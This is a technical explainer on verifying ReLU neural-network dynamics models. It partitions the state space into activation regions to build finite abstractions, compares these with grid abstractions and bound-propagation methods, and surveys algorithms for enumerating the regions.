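# Partitioning the state space of a neural dynamics model by ReLU activation regions

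## ReLU networks as models of dynamics, and what a finite abstraction is

A neural dynamics model is a neural network trained to predict how a system moves. It computes the next state from the current one, x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where x(t) is a vector of n numbers such as positions and speeds. Engineers train such networks on recorded trajectories when the physics is too complicated to write down. Verifying the model means proving a statement about all of its trajectories, for example that no trajectory starting in a given set ever enters an unsafe set. One established method divides the state space into finitely many cells and searches a graph of the possible moves between them. The cells are usually the boxes of a regular grid. But the weights of a ReLU network already divide the state space into convex pieces, and a verifier can use these as the cells. On each piece, f is an affine map x →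 Ax + b.

Many models also take a control input u. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) points out that when the controller is a network, composing it with the model gives a single network for the closed loop, so the form x(t+1) = f(x(t)) covers that case too. A proof about f applies to the network but does not automatically apply to the physical system. To extend a predicted move to the system, *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* (Yang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) requires the predicted states to lie inside the target cell with a margin at least as wide as the network's maximum prediction error.

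### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max{0, z}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer of a ReLU network takes the vector z from the previous layer, applies the affine map Wz + b with its own trained weight matrix W and bias vector b, and then applies the ReLU to every entry. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Each entry belongs to one neuron, which is on if the number entering its ReLU is positive and off otherwise. The ReLUs supply all the nonlinearity. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) notes that without them the whole network would collapse into one affine map.

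If we fix which neurons are on and which are off, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero. Both operations are linear, so each layer is an affine map, and so is the composition of the layers. Therefore f(x) = Ax + b for every x that produces this on/off pattern. With the pattern fixed, the input to each neuron is also an affine function of x, so these x are defined by linear inequalities, one per neuron. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states as a theorem that the graph of the network's function is the projection of a union of polyhedra, one for each pattern. There are finitely many patterns, so f has finitely many affine pieces. It is also continuous, because a neuron switches between on and off where its input is zero, and both settings output zero there.

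A network with two hidden neurons makes this concrete. On the interval [0, 1], let

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

Only the first neuron is on up to x = 1/2, and f rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. The second neuron comes on beyond 1/2, and f falls back to 0 with slope −2. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves layer by layer that a ReLU network in one dimension is piecewise affine, because an affine layer creates no new breakpoints and a ReLU applied to an affine piece adds at most one, where the piece crosses zero. In higher dimensions, the breakpoints become flat faces between neighbouring polytopes, which are bounded sets cut out by finitely many linear inequalities.

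Control theorists studied piecewise affine (PWA) systems before anyone trained networks to produce them. A PWA system has a state space divided into polytopes, each with its own map x → Ax + b. In *Formal Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, Yordanov and Belta (2010) verified two PWA models of small gene networks, one with 9 regions and the other with 27. A ReLU dynamics model on a bounded domain is also a PWA system, but training determines its regions, and there are usually more of them. For example, a randomly initialised network in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) has 166 regions with only two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons.

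### The graph of cells

A finite abstraction is a directed graph built from finitely many cells that cover the state space. It has one node per cell, and an edge from cell P to cell Q if f(P), the set of states reached from P in one step, intersects Q. Yordanov and Belta call this graph the quotient transition system, because it treats all the states in a cell as equivalent. For trajectories that leave the domain, they add a node, "out", whose only edge leads back to itself. A cell that contains any unsafe state counts as unsafe.

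A proof on the graph holds for the model because every trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on traces a path in the graph. By definition, the graph has an edge from the cell containing x(t) to the cell containing x(t+1). If no path from an initial cell reaches an unsafe cell, then no trajectory starting in an initial cell reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. A finite search of the graph can therefore check infinitely many trajectories.

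This argument requires an edge for every real move, but it allows extra edges. A verifier may therefore overestimate f(P), add a few unnecessary edges, and still produce a sound abstraction, meaning one whose safety implies the safety of the model. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists ways people lose soundness in practice, including cells that fail to cover the domain, missed transitions, and edges deleted without a certificate. Yang and colleagues did the last of these when they abstracted two 20-neuron ReLU models of handwriting into graphs of 28 and 27 boxes. They removed some of the edges from a box to itself based on how long sampled trajectories stayed in the box. Samples can miss a trajectory that never leaves, so the guarantee then depends on an assumption about the samples.

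A path to an unsafe cell does not by itself prove that the model can reach that cell, because the path may be spurious, meaning that no trajectory of the model follows it. Peper and colleagues describe a check that computes the image of the whole first cell, keeps only the part that lies in the path's second cell, and repeats the process from that part along the path. If nothing is left at some step, the path is spurious. The usual remedy is refinement, which *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes as subdividing the abstract states so that spurious paths disappear. Ideally, refinement ends in a bisimulation, a partition in which all states in a cell can move to the same cells, but many systems have no finite bisimulation.

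### Grids, and how to bound an image

A grid divides each of the n axes into m intervals, giving m^n box-shaped cells. Peper and colleagues use a vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading as their running example, for which ten intervals per axis give 1,000 cells. At the same resolution, a six-dimensional state needs a million cells and a ten-dimensional state needs ten billion. Finding the edges takes even more computation if the verifier tests every pair of cells, since the number of pairs is the square of the number of cells. The advantages of a grid are that the user picks m, the cells take little memory, and finding the cell that contains a given state is trivial.

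The edges are difficult to compute because a grid box usually overlaps several of the network's affine pieces, and its image can then be a bent, nonconvex set. Adams and colleagues say that computing this image exactly is intractable and, like most people who work with grids, compute a larger, simpler set that contains it.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron from layer to layer. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes its bounds as easy to compute but typically loose, and the two-neuron network above shows why. On the box [1/4, 3/4], the first term, 2·ReLU(x), lies between 1/2 and 3/2, and the second, 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the intervals gives [−1/2, 3/2], while the true image is [1/2, 1]. The network never reaches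 the lower limit of −1/2 because that value combines the smallest first term, at x = 1/4, with the largest second term, at x = 3/4. In a deep network, the excess from one layer enters the next, and the over-approximation grows from layer to layer, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains.

Linear relaxation keeps track of x. The method, known as CROWN or DeepPoly, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over the range of its input and then substitutes these lines backwards until only x remains. In the example the input z = x − 1/2 of the second neuron runs from −1/4 to 1/4. Over that range ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1/4)/2 and above the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line gives

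f(x) ≥ 2x − 2(x − 1/4) = 1/2,

which is exact. The lower line gives f(x) ≤ 2x − 4α(x − 1/2). With α = 0 or α = 1 the largest value of the right-hand side is 3/2, and with α = 1/2 it is 1, again exact. A variant called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks the methods in the order one would expect: interval propagation is the fastest and loosest, and α-CROWN is slower but the tightest of the incomplete methods, those that can fail to prove a true statement. That it hits the true image here is luck that comes with a very small network.

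### Relaxation error and aggregation error

The gap between [−1/2, 3/2] and [1/2, 1] is relaxation error, the excess in a computed image that comes from replacing the network with simpler bounds inside a cell. It adds edges to the graph that no state in the cell follows, in this case edges to cells below 1/2 and out of the domain. Smaller cells reduce the error, and it can vanish. LeCates and Wu call a neuron stable if its bounds show that it is always on or always off over the input box, and for a stable neuron the linear relaxation is exact. If a cell lies inside a single affine piece with a fixed on/off pattern, no neuron changes state within it, so no relaxation is needed. The image of a polytope is then another polytope, which the verifier can compute exactly, although enclosing the result in a box can reintroduce some excess.

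Exact images do not remove the other kind of error, aggregation error, which is excess behaviour that comes from discarding where in a cell the state lies. Suppose a conveyor belt carries every item forward by 0.4 metres per step, over a floor divided into cells one metre long. The map f(x) = x + 0.4 is affine, and every edge of the graph is genuine. Some items in the first cell pass into the second, and some items in the second pass into the third, so the graph contains a two-step path from the first cell to the third. No item can follow this path, because an item advances only 0.8 metres in two steps, and one that starts before the one-metre mark is still short of two metres. Items that cross into the second cell land near its beginning, but only those near its end go on to the third in the next step. The graph joins the two moves because it records the cell and not the position within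 it.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, give an example with the curved map x → x² on [0, 1], divided into five equal cells. The cell from 0.6 to 0.8 correctly has an edge to itself, because some states in it stay there for one step (0.79² is about 0.62). The graph therefore allows a state to stay in this cell forever. But no state stays for two steps, because that would require x⁴ ≥ 0.6 and so a starting point above 0.88, which is outside the cell.

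A grid abstraction can label every state unsafe, even when the system is linear. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) gives the example of a harmonic oscillator whose state circles the origin of a plane that contains an obstacle. On a rectangular grid of unit cells, a cell is unsafe if it touches the obstacle or contains a state that leads into an unsafe cell. Applying this rule backwards from the obstacle eventually makes every cell in the plane unsafe.

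Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also prove a lower bound that applies to cells of any shape, including those taken from a network's affine pieces. For a fixed time horizon, the number of cells needed to keep the average deviation between the graph's trajectories and the real ones below a given level grows exponentially with the dimension n. But this bound concerns accuracy averaged over all starting states, and checking a particular safety property may require far less than that.

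### Linear programs, and what exact cells cost

Much of the computation with polytopes reduces to linear programming, which means minimising a linear function subject to a finite list of linear inequalities. Solvers handle large linear programs quickly, and their worst-case running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For abstractions, the function to minimise often does not matter, and the verifier only checks whether the inequalities have a solution.

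Two uses recur. One is to find out whether an on/off pattern ever occurs. In the two-neuron network, "first neuron off, second neuron on" requires x ≤ 0 and x > 1/2, which has no solution, so that pattern has no region. The other is to decide whether an edge exists. Let P be the set of x with Gx ≤ g, let Q be the set with Hx ≤ h, and let f(x) = Ax + b on all of P. Then the graph has an edge from P to Q exactly when the inequalities

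Gx ≤ g and H(Ax + b) ≤ h

have a common solution, which is a linear program in n variables. If f is not affine on P, the exact test has to allow each unstable neuron to be either on or off. Huchette and colleagues describe the standard formulation with one yes/no variable per neuron, a mixed-integer program, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of those variables.

When the network is affine on each cell, the image of a cell can be computed exactly, and testing for an edge between cells is exact and takes little compute. This removes relaxation error but leaves aggregation error unchanged. The user also can't choose the resolution, because the weights determine the number and location of the cells, even in parts of the state space where the property being verified needs only a few. With a grid, the user chooses the number of cells but accepts looser edges. The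 question is whether removing relaxation error justifies giving up control over the number of cells.

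## Activation regions, linear regions and other choices of cell

A verifier that uses the pieces of a ReLU network as cells needs the linear inequalities that bound each piece and the affine map that holds inside it. Both follow from the activation pattern, which records whether each neuron is off (0) or on (1) at a given state. An activation region is the set of all states that share a pattern.

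### From a pattern to a polytope and its map

Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃. Fix a pattern, and let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of the first layer that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Let D₂ do the same for the second layer. Multiplying by D₁ has the same effect as the ReLUs have under this pattern. Throughout the region, therefore,

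f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out gives f(x) = Ax + b, with

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and b = W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃.

The inequalities come from the same calculation, stopped just before each layer's ReLUs are applied. The inputs to the first layer's ReLUs are the entries of W₁x + b₁, and the inputs to the second layer's are the entries of W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Each entry is an affine function of x that must be greater than zero if the pattern has that neuron on, and at most zero if the pattern has it off. This gives one inequality per neuron, and the same method applies to further layers.

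D₁ appears in the inequalities of the second layer, so the line on which a second-layer neuron switches can change direction wherever it crosses the switching line of a first-layer neuron. Huchette and colleagues describe these boundaries as looking bent from the input space, which cannot happen with a single hidden layer.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(−x₂). The second layer applies the ReLU to −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, to h₂ and to h₃. The network's output is the first of these results minus the second plus the third, which equals max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)). A dynamics model of a two-dimensional state needs two outputs,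 so let the second output be half of the second result minus the third, (h₂ − h₃)/2, which equals x₂/2. Trajectories of this model that start in the square [−4, 4]² stay in it, so the square can serve as the domain.

At the state (1, 3), the first layer outputs (1, 3, 0). The second layer receives (2, 3, 0) and passes it on unchanged, and the next state is (−1, 1.5). The pattern is 110 110, so D₁ and D₂ both have the diagonal (1, 1, 0). Under this pattern the first layer outputs (x₁, x₂, 0), subject to

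x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, −x₂ ≤ 0,

and the second layer receives (x₂ − x₁, x₂, 0), subject to

x₂ − x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, 0 ≤ 0.

Only the inequalities x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁ are needed to define the region, because they imply the other four. Vincent and Schwager find that in larger networks, too, many of the inequalities repeat or follow from others. The affine map on this region sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, x₂/2).

Six neurons allow 64 patterns, but only seven of them occur:

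| Pattern | States | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 110 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > x₁ | (−x₁, x₂/2) |
| 110 010 | x₁ > 0, 0 < x₂ ≤ x₁ | (−x₂, x₂/2) |
| 100 000 | x₁ > 0, x₂ = 0 | (0, 0) |
| 101 001 | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | (−x₂, x₂/2) |
| 001 001 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ < 0 | (−x₂, x₂/2) |
| 000 000 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ = 0 | (0, 0) |
| 010 110 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | (0, x₂/2) |

The fourth neuron switches along a bent boundary, which follows the line x₂ = 0 where x₁ is negative and the line x₂ = x₁ where x₁ is positive.

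### Six definitions of a region

The table lists seven regions but only three different full-dimensional maps, and two of the regions are line segments. The number of "linear regions" in the network therefore depends on the definition. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent, which give 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions for their example. The extra output x₂/2 does not change these counts, because it is the same affine function everywhere.

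| Kind of region | What it is | Shape | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All states with one activation pattern | Convex, possibly low-dimensional | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | Convex | 5 |
| Convex region | A piece of the smallest possible division into polyhedra that meet face to face, with f affine on each | Convex, but the division is often not unique | 4 |
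| Open connected region | A largest open, connected set on which f is affine | Possibly nonconvex | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest closed, connected, full-dimensional set on which f is affine | Possibly nonconvex, and may overlap others | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest full-dimensional set on which f is affine | Possibly nonconvex or disconnected | 3 |

Dropping the two segments reduces the count from seven to five. Three of the remaining regions share the map (−x₂, x₂/2). Two of these, 110 010 and 101 001, meet along the positive x₁-axis and form one convex piece, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁, which leaves four. Adding the third, 001 001, gives a set that spans 225 degrees around the origin. This set is connected but not convex, so it counts as one region under the last three definitions and as two under the definition of a convex region. The cut between those two can run down the negative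 x₂-axis or along a slightly tilted line, so the set of convex regions is not unique.

Other functions separate the definitions that agree here. Stargalla and colleagues reproduce one by Zanotti,

min(x₂, max(−1, −x₁), max(3 − 2x₁, −x₁)),

which equals −x₁ on two full-dimensional pieces, one with x₁ ≤ 1 and the other with x₁ ≥ 3. Between them, the function also equals −x₁ along the segment from (1, −1) to (3, −3), although it equals x₂ on either side of that segment. The segment is enough to join the two pieces into one closed connected region, so there are four closed connected regions and five open ones. The segment also lies inside the region where the function is x₂, so two closed connected regions overlap there. With no such segment, two separate pieces with the same map still form a single affine region. A simple case in one dimension is a tent-shaped function that is zero to the left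 of the tent and zero to the right.

These differences make it hard to compare published counts. Stargalla and colleagues tabulate the definitions used in 22 papers and trace several small errors in the literature to confusion between them. Terminology also varies. Vincent and Schwager report 166 "affine regions" for their randomly initialised network, but these are polyhedra with distinct activation patterns, which most researchers would call activation regions.

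Activation regions have practical advantages for an abstraction. The verifier can write down a region's inequalities and map once it has the pattern, without comparing the region with its neighbours. The regions are also convex, so the verifier can check whether an edge exists with one linear program. Using nonconvex or disconnected cells saves little work, because the verifier has to store each one as a union of polytopes and solve a linear program for each pair of polytopes. Convex regions would work equally well once found, but finding the fewest takes extra computation, and even counting regions is intractable in general under all six definitions. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) also uses activation regions, for continuous-time models. It turns a ReLU network into a hybrid automaton, a graph in which each node has its own differential equation, with exactly one node per configuration of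 the hidden neurons.

By contrast, *REALM* (2026), which uses activation patterns to explain networks, merges the cells of the exact division into a few larger ones on which the network is approximately affine, because the exact division can contain many tiny cells, some of them single points. A verifier could do this too, but it would have to bound the approximation error in each larger cell, which reintroduces relaxation error.

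### Neighbours with the same map

The boundary between two neighbouring activation regions can help the verifier even when the regions share an affine map and the dynamics are therefore the same on both sides. In the example, using the seven activation regions as cells gives each cell exactly one outgoing edge. The states of 001 001 all move to 101 001, and those of 101 001 stay there. All three regions with x₂ > 0 lead to 010 110, and the two segments lead to 000 000. So the partition is a bisimulation, and the graph proves that a trajectory starting at x₂ < 0 never reaches x₂ > 0.

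Merging 110 010 and 101 001, with the segment between them, gives the single convex cell x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ x₁. States in the lower part of this cell stay in it, while states in the upper part move to 010 110, so the graph has a self-loop on the merged cell and an edge from it to 010 110. The graph now has a path from 001 001 through the merged cell to 010 110, which leads from x₂ < 0 to x₂ > 0. No trajectory follows this path, but its existence breaks the proof for the smaller partition. This is entirely due to aggregation error, since the map in the merged cell is still exact.

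In this example, the boundary happened to fall where one was needed to verify the property. In a trained network, most boundaries between regions with the same map will be unrelated to the property, and keeping them only enlarges the graph. Merging such regions is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the number of cells. It never harms soundness, but the verifier may later have to split some of the merged cells again.

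### States on a boundary

Yordanov and Belta define their piecewise affine systems on open polytopes, which exclude their boundaries. They argue that this is enough in practice, because the boundaries have zero volume and no real device can detect an exact equality. The two exceptions they name are trajectories that start on a boundary and remain on boundaries, and trajectories that start inside a cell and later "vanish" into a boundary. Both need special conditions on the dynamics. In *Formal Verification and Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Belta also assumes that every matrix A is invertible, so only a set of states with zero volume can land on a boundary in one step.

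In ReLU models those special conditions are common. Each neuron that is off puts a zero on the diagonal of D₁ or D₂, and enough zeros make A singular. The dimension of a region's image is at most the smallest number of neurons that are on in any layer, which Huchette and colleagues call the bottleneck effect. In the example, region 010 110 has only one neuron on in the first layer, so the whole two-dimensional region maps to points on the line x₁ = 0, which is its boundary with region 110 110.

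In this example, a verifier that leaves out boundaries can wrongly certify a state as safe. Suppose the unsafe set is a small square centred on (0, 1). The state (−2, 2) moves to (0, 1) in one step, so it is not safe. But (0, 1) lies on a boundary, so no open cell contains it. The image of region 010 110 touches no open cell, so the graph has no edge for the step that every state in the region takes, and a search finds no path to the unsafe set. Not every network has this problem. Vincent and Schwager tested the maps of their learned systems and found many of them invertible, with no singular A in any region. A verifier that relies on open cells has to run this test first.

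A simpler remedy is to close the cells by replacing every > with ≥. Because f is continuous, neighbouring maps agree on their shared boundary, so the verifier can apply any of them there. A boundary state then belongs to several cells, but verification remains sound because the graph has an edge from every cell that contains x(t) to every cell that contains x(t+1). The verifier can also drop the low-dimensional activation regions, which, as Huchette and colleagues note, lie entirely on the boundaries of other regions.

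Closed cells add edges, because an image that only touches a cell now counts as entering it. The example is close to the worst case. All five closed regions contain the origin, which maps to itself, so every cell has an edge to every cell and the graph can't be used to prove anything. This happens because the network has no biases, so all its regions meet at a fixed point. Trained networks normally have biases, so the extra edges should be less of a problem for them.

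Where they do matter, the verifier can keep the strict inequalities and use the activation regions as the patterns define them. These regions are disjoint and, if the low-dimensional ones are included, cover the whole space. Linear programming solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so a standard method is to replace each condition a·x > c with a·x ≥ c + t and maximise t subject to t ≤ 1. The strict conditions have a common solution exactly when the largest t is positive. If rounding errors leave the sign of t in doubt, keeping the edge preserves soundness.

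### Cuts for the unsafe set

Training places the boundaries of the activation regions without regard to the property to be proved. For example, Belta analyses a model of a genetic toggle switch to find the initial states from which the variable R1 eventually stays above 80 and R2 below 20. There is no reason for a region's faces to coincide with such thresholds.

In the example network, let the unsafe set be x₁ ≥ 3. The line x₁ = 3 runs through the regions 110 110, 110 010 and 101 001, and through the segment 100 000. A cell that contains any unsafe state counts as unsafe, so all four are unsafe. Every state with x₂ < 0 then counts as leading to an unsafe cell, because its next state lies in 101 001. Most of these are false alarms. For example, from (1, −1), the model goes to (1, −0.5) and then steadily closer to the origin.

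The remedy is to split each of these regions along x₁ = 3. Yordanov and Belta handle arbitrary linear inequalities this way, which produces a piecewise affine system in which some cells have identical dynamics. Each half keeps the map of the whole region and gains one inequality, so it is still a polytope, and images and edges remain exact. An unsafe set with several faces needs several cuts, and we must first enclose one with a curved edge in a polytope or a union of polytopes. We can also build the cuts into the network by adding a first-layer neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − 3) and has zero outgoing weights. This leaves f unchanged but splits every activation region that the line crosses, so an unmodified program that lists activation regions will produce the extra cells.

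Because the cells are closed, a state with x₁ = 3 belongs to the cells on both sides of the cut, so a rule that labels a cell unsafe if it contains any unsafe state would label both sides unsafe. It is enough to label only the cells with x₁ ≥ 3 unsafe. If a trajectory reaches x₁ = 3 exactly, the graph has an edge to every cell that contains the new state, including the unsafe one, so the verifier still detects the violation. The verifier only has to check separately that no initial state is unsafe.

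Splitting a region can also remove a useful property of the original partition. Before the cut, all states of 101 001 moved to the same cell. Afterwards, the half with x₁ < 3 has edges to both halves, because its states with x₂ > −3 move to the safe side and the others move to the unsafe side. To separate them, the verifier has to cut again along x₂ = −3.

### Regions in the space of states and inputs

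If the model has a control input u, its full input is the pair (x, u), and the derivation gives polytopes in the joint space of states and inputs, each with a map x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + b. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) also defines piecewise affine systems by a polyhedral partition of the state-input space. A pendulum model learned by Vincent and Schwager has 217 regions in the three-dimensional space of angle, angular speed and torque, although the pendulum's state has only two dimensions.

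The obvious way to get cells in the state space is to project each region, keeping every x for which some u puts (x, u) in the region. But these projections overlap. Consider

f(x, u) = x/2 + ReLU(x + u)/4,

with x and u both between −1 and 1. The one neuron is on where x + u > 0, so there are two regions, with a slanted boundary between them. At x = 0.5, the input u = 0 turns the neuron on and u = −1 turns it off, so this state lies in both projections. So does every other state except x = −1. Dividing the state space more finely does not help, because however short an interval of states is, some input puts the switching point inside it.

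If the controller is a fixed ReLU network, the difficulty disappears because the regions of the closed loop lie in the state space. Vincent and Schwager compute these regions for an aeroplane that taxis using a camera. They combine a network that predicts the camera image, one that steers and one that models the aeroplane's motion. The result holds only for that controller.

If the input is free, the verifier can work in the joint space and project onto the state space at the end. Projecting the regions first would lose the information about which inputs go with which states. To find the states from which some input leads into a target set, the verifier collects the pairs (x, u) that lead there, region by region, and projects their union onto the state space. The projections may overlap, but this doesn't affect the union. If the target must be reached whatever the input, for instance because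 u is a disturbance, the verifier collects the pairs that miss the target, projects them, and removes the result from the state space. Vincent and Schwager combine these steps for systems with both a control input and a disturbance.

A graph can also use separate cells for states and inputs. Let P and Q be state cells and V an input cell. The graph has an edge from P to Q labeled V if some activation region contains a pair (x, u) with x in P, u in V and Ax + Bu + b in Q. Checking for an edge takes one linear program for each activation region that overlaps P × V. The edges are exact for each combination of P and V, but the graph no longer records which input in V or which region produced the move.

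In *Temporal Logic Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2012) avoid the overlap by assuming that the state alone determines which map applies. In each state cell, they group the inputs by the set of cells the system can reach under them. They keep only groups large enough to contain a ball of a chosen radius, so that a small error in the applied input cannot change the outcome. They add that the method also works when the input space has its own partition and each pair of state and input cells has its own map. A slanted boundary such as x + u = 0 does not fit that scheme either, because the regions it separates are not made up of such pairs.

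For a ReLU model, the assumption that the state alone determines the map is strong. Suppose two neighbouring state cells have maps A₁x + B₁u + b₁ and A₂x + B₂u + b₂. Because the network is continuous, the maps must agree at every boundary state for every allowed u, which requires B₁ = B₂. The same holds for every pair of neighbours, so B is the same everywhere and the model has the form g(x) + Bu, where g is a ReLU network. An engineer can impose this form before training and then use the activation regions of g as state cells with no overlap. The form suits the pendulum fairly well, because torque adds to the angular acceleration in the same way at every angle. For the taxiing aeroplane it is an approximation, because the heading changes with the tangent of the rudder angle.

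## Algorithms that list the regions of a trained network

A verifier can compute a region's inequalities and affine map from its activation pattern by matrix multiplication, but it must first find the patterns that occur. A network with N neurons has 2^N conceivable patterns. Testing each one with a linear program is practical for the example network's six neurons, but 40 neurons allow about a trillion patterns. Very few of these patterns occur; for example, a 40-neuron dynamics model that Vincent and Schwager trained has only 248 regions. Practical algorithms build up the list of regions without generating most of the patterns that don't occur.

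### Splitting layer by layer

*Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (Robinson, Rasheed and San, 2019) starts with the whole domain as a single region and divides it one layer at a time. For each region, the algorithm stores the affine map from the state to the output of the layers processed so far. Because this map is affine, each neuron of the next layer switches on or off along a hyperplane within the region (a line if the state is two-dimensional). The algorithm solves a linear program to check whether the hyperplane crosses the region. If it does, the algorithm splits the region in two and adds one inequality to each part. After the layer's last neuron, it sets the rows for inactive neurons in each region's map to zero and moves to the next layer.

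In the example network, the first two neurons cut the square along x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, which gives four regions. The third neuron switches along the same line as the second, x₂ = 0, so it adds no regions. In the second layer, only the first neuron makes a new cut, along x₂ = x₁ in the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, which gives the five proper activation regions. The two line segments never appear because every cut produces two full-dimensional pieces.

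Most of the computation goes into checking which regions in a growing list each hyperplane crosses. Robinson and colleagues reduce the number of checks by storing the regions in a binary tree, in which each split region is the parent of its two parts. A hyperplane that misses a parent also misses all its descendants, so the program can skip them.

The program converted randomly initialised networks with up to four inputs and three layers. The largest had 31,835 regions and took about a minute on a six-core desktop computer. Splitting time was roughly proportional to the number of regions found and hardly depended on the size of the individual linear programs. Adding inputs increased the running time mainly by producing more regions, and beyond four inputs the running times became intractable. The program can split each region independently, so using all six cores made it nearly six times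 as fast.

*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) goes through the layers in the same order, but recursively. Its algorithm starts with the inequalities that define the unit cube, and each recursive call adds those of the next layer.

### Composing the lists of separate layers

García Soto and Prabhakar (2025), in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation*, treat each layer as a separate network, list its affine pieces, and then combine the lists. They designed the algorithm for neural networks that control linear systems, but it does not depend on that use.

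Suppose the program has a list for a function f and another for a function g that takes the output of f as its input. It goes through every pair of a piece P of f, with map x → Ax + b, and a piece Q of g, with map y → Cy + d. The points of P that f sends into Q satisfy the inequalities of P together with those of Q applied to Ax + b, so they form a polyhedron. On this polyhedron the composition is the affine map

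x → CAx + Cb + d.

Many pairs give an empty polyhedron, and the program discards those.

Composition is associative, so the layers can be grouped in any way that keeps their order without changing the final list. García Soto and Prabhakar describe the grouping by a binary tree whose leaves are the layers. With a balanced tree for a four-layer network, one processor can combine layers 1 and 2 while another combines layers 3 and 4, and the two results are then joined. A balanced tree also saves work after retraining. If only layer 4 changes, updating the list requires repeating two compositions, compared with all three for a tree that starts with layers 3 and 4 and then adds layers 2 and 1. For L layers, the number of repeated compositions grows with log L in a balanced tree and with L in a lopsided one.

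Listing each layer's pieces separately wastes computation because the list covers every possible input to that layer, including inputs the earlier layers never produce. A layer with seven inputs and seven neurons can have 128 pieces, so combining two such layers can mean testing 16,384 pairs, even if the earlier layers reach only a few of the pieces. Splitting layer by layer avoids this because it only looks for cuts inside regions it has already found.

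García Soto and Prabhakar tested the algorithm on randomly generated networks and published six of the results:

| Layers | Most neurons in a layer | Theoretical bound on regions | Regions found | Listing single layers (s) | Composing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 32 | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 6 | 2,048 | 13 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.05 million | 205 | 0.019 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 8.39 million | 10 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
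| 5 | 7 | 33.6 million | 6,519 | 0.021 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 7 | 268 million | 12,787 | 0.022 | 138.0 |

The bounds are powers of two, as they would be if every combination of on and off occurred. In the last network the bound is about 21,000 times the actual count. Nearly all the time is spent on composing, not on listing the pieces of single layers.

García Soto and Prabhakar conclude that the running time depends on the number of regions rather than the size of the network. Their fourth network supports this conclusion. It has one more layer than the third and a bound eight times as high, but it has only 10 regions and took half a second, while the third has 205 regions and took 12.3 seconds. The relation is loose, however, since the fifth network took only 18.1 seconds for 6,519 regions. This is probably because the running time depends on how many pairs the program tests, including those that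 turn out to be empty, and the number of regions does not determine how many pairs are tested.

### Marching from one region to the next

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), completes one region at a time. It starts at a single state and moves outwards through neighbouring regions until it has covered the domain.

The program first picks a state in the interior of a region and runs the network on it to get the activation pattern. In the example network, the state (1, 3) has the pattern 110 110. The program then computes the region's closed inequalities from the pattern and adds those that define the domain, here the square [−4, 4]².

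Next, the program finds which inequalities form the faces of the polytope. It scales them so that they are comparable and deletes duplicates. For each remaining inequality a·x ≤ c, it maximises a·x subject to all the other inequalities. If the maximum is at most c, the others imply this inequality, so the program deletes it. In the example, two sides of the triangle, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = x₁, come from neurons, and the third, x₂ = 4, comes from the boundary of the domain.

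Finding the redundant inequalities can take one linear program per neuron for every region, so Vincent and Schwager compute a box around the polytope. A neuron whose switching hyperplane misses the box cannot form a face, so its inequality is redundant. This check finds about 90% of the redundant inequalities.

Each face that is not on the edge of the domain borders a neighbouring region. The program works out the neighbour's pattern and adds it to a queue, unless it has already queued or processed that pattern. It then takes the next pattern from the queue and repeats the process until the queue is empty.

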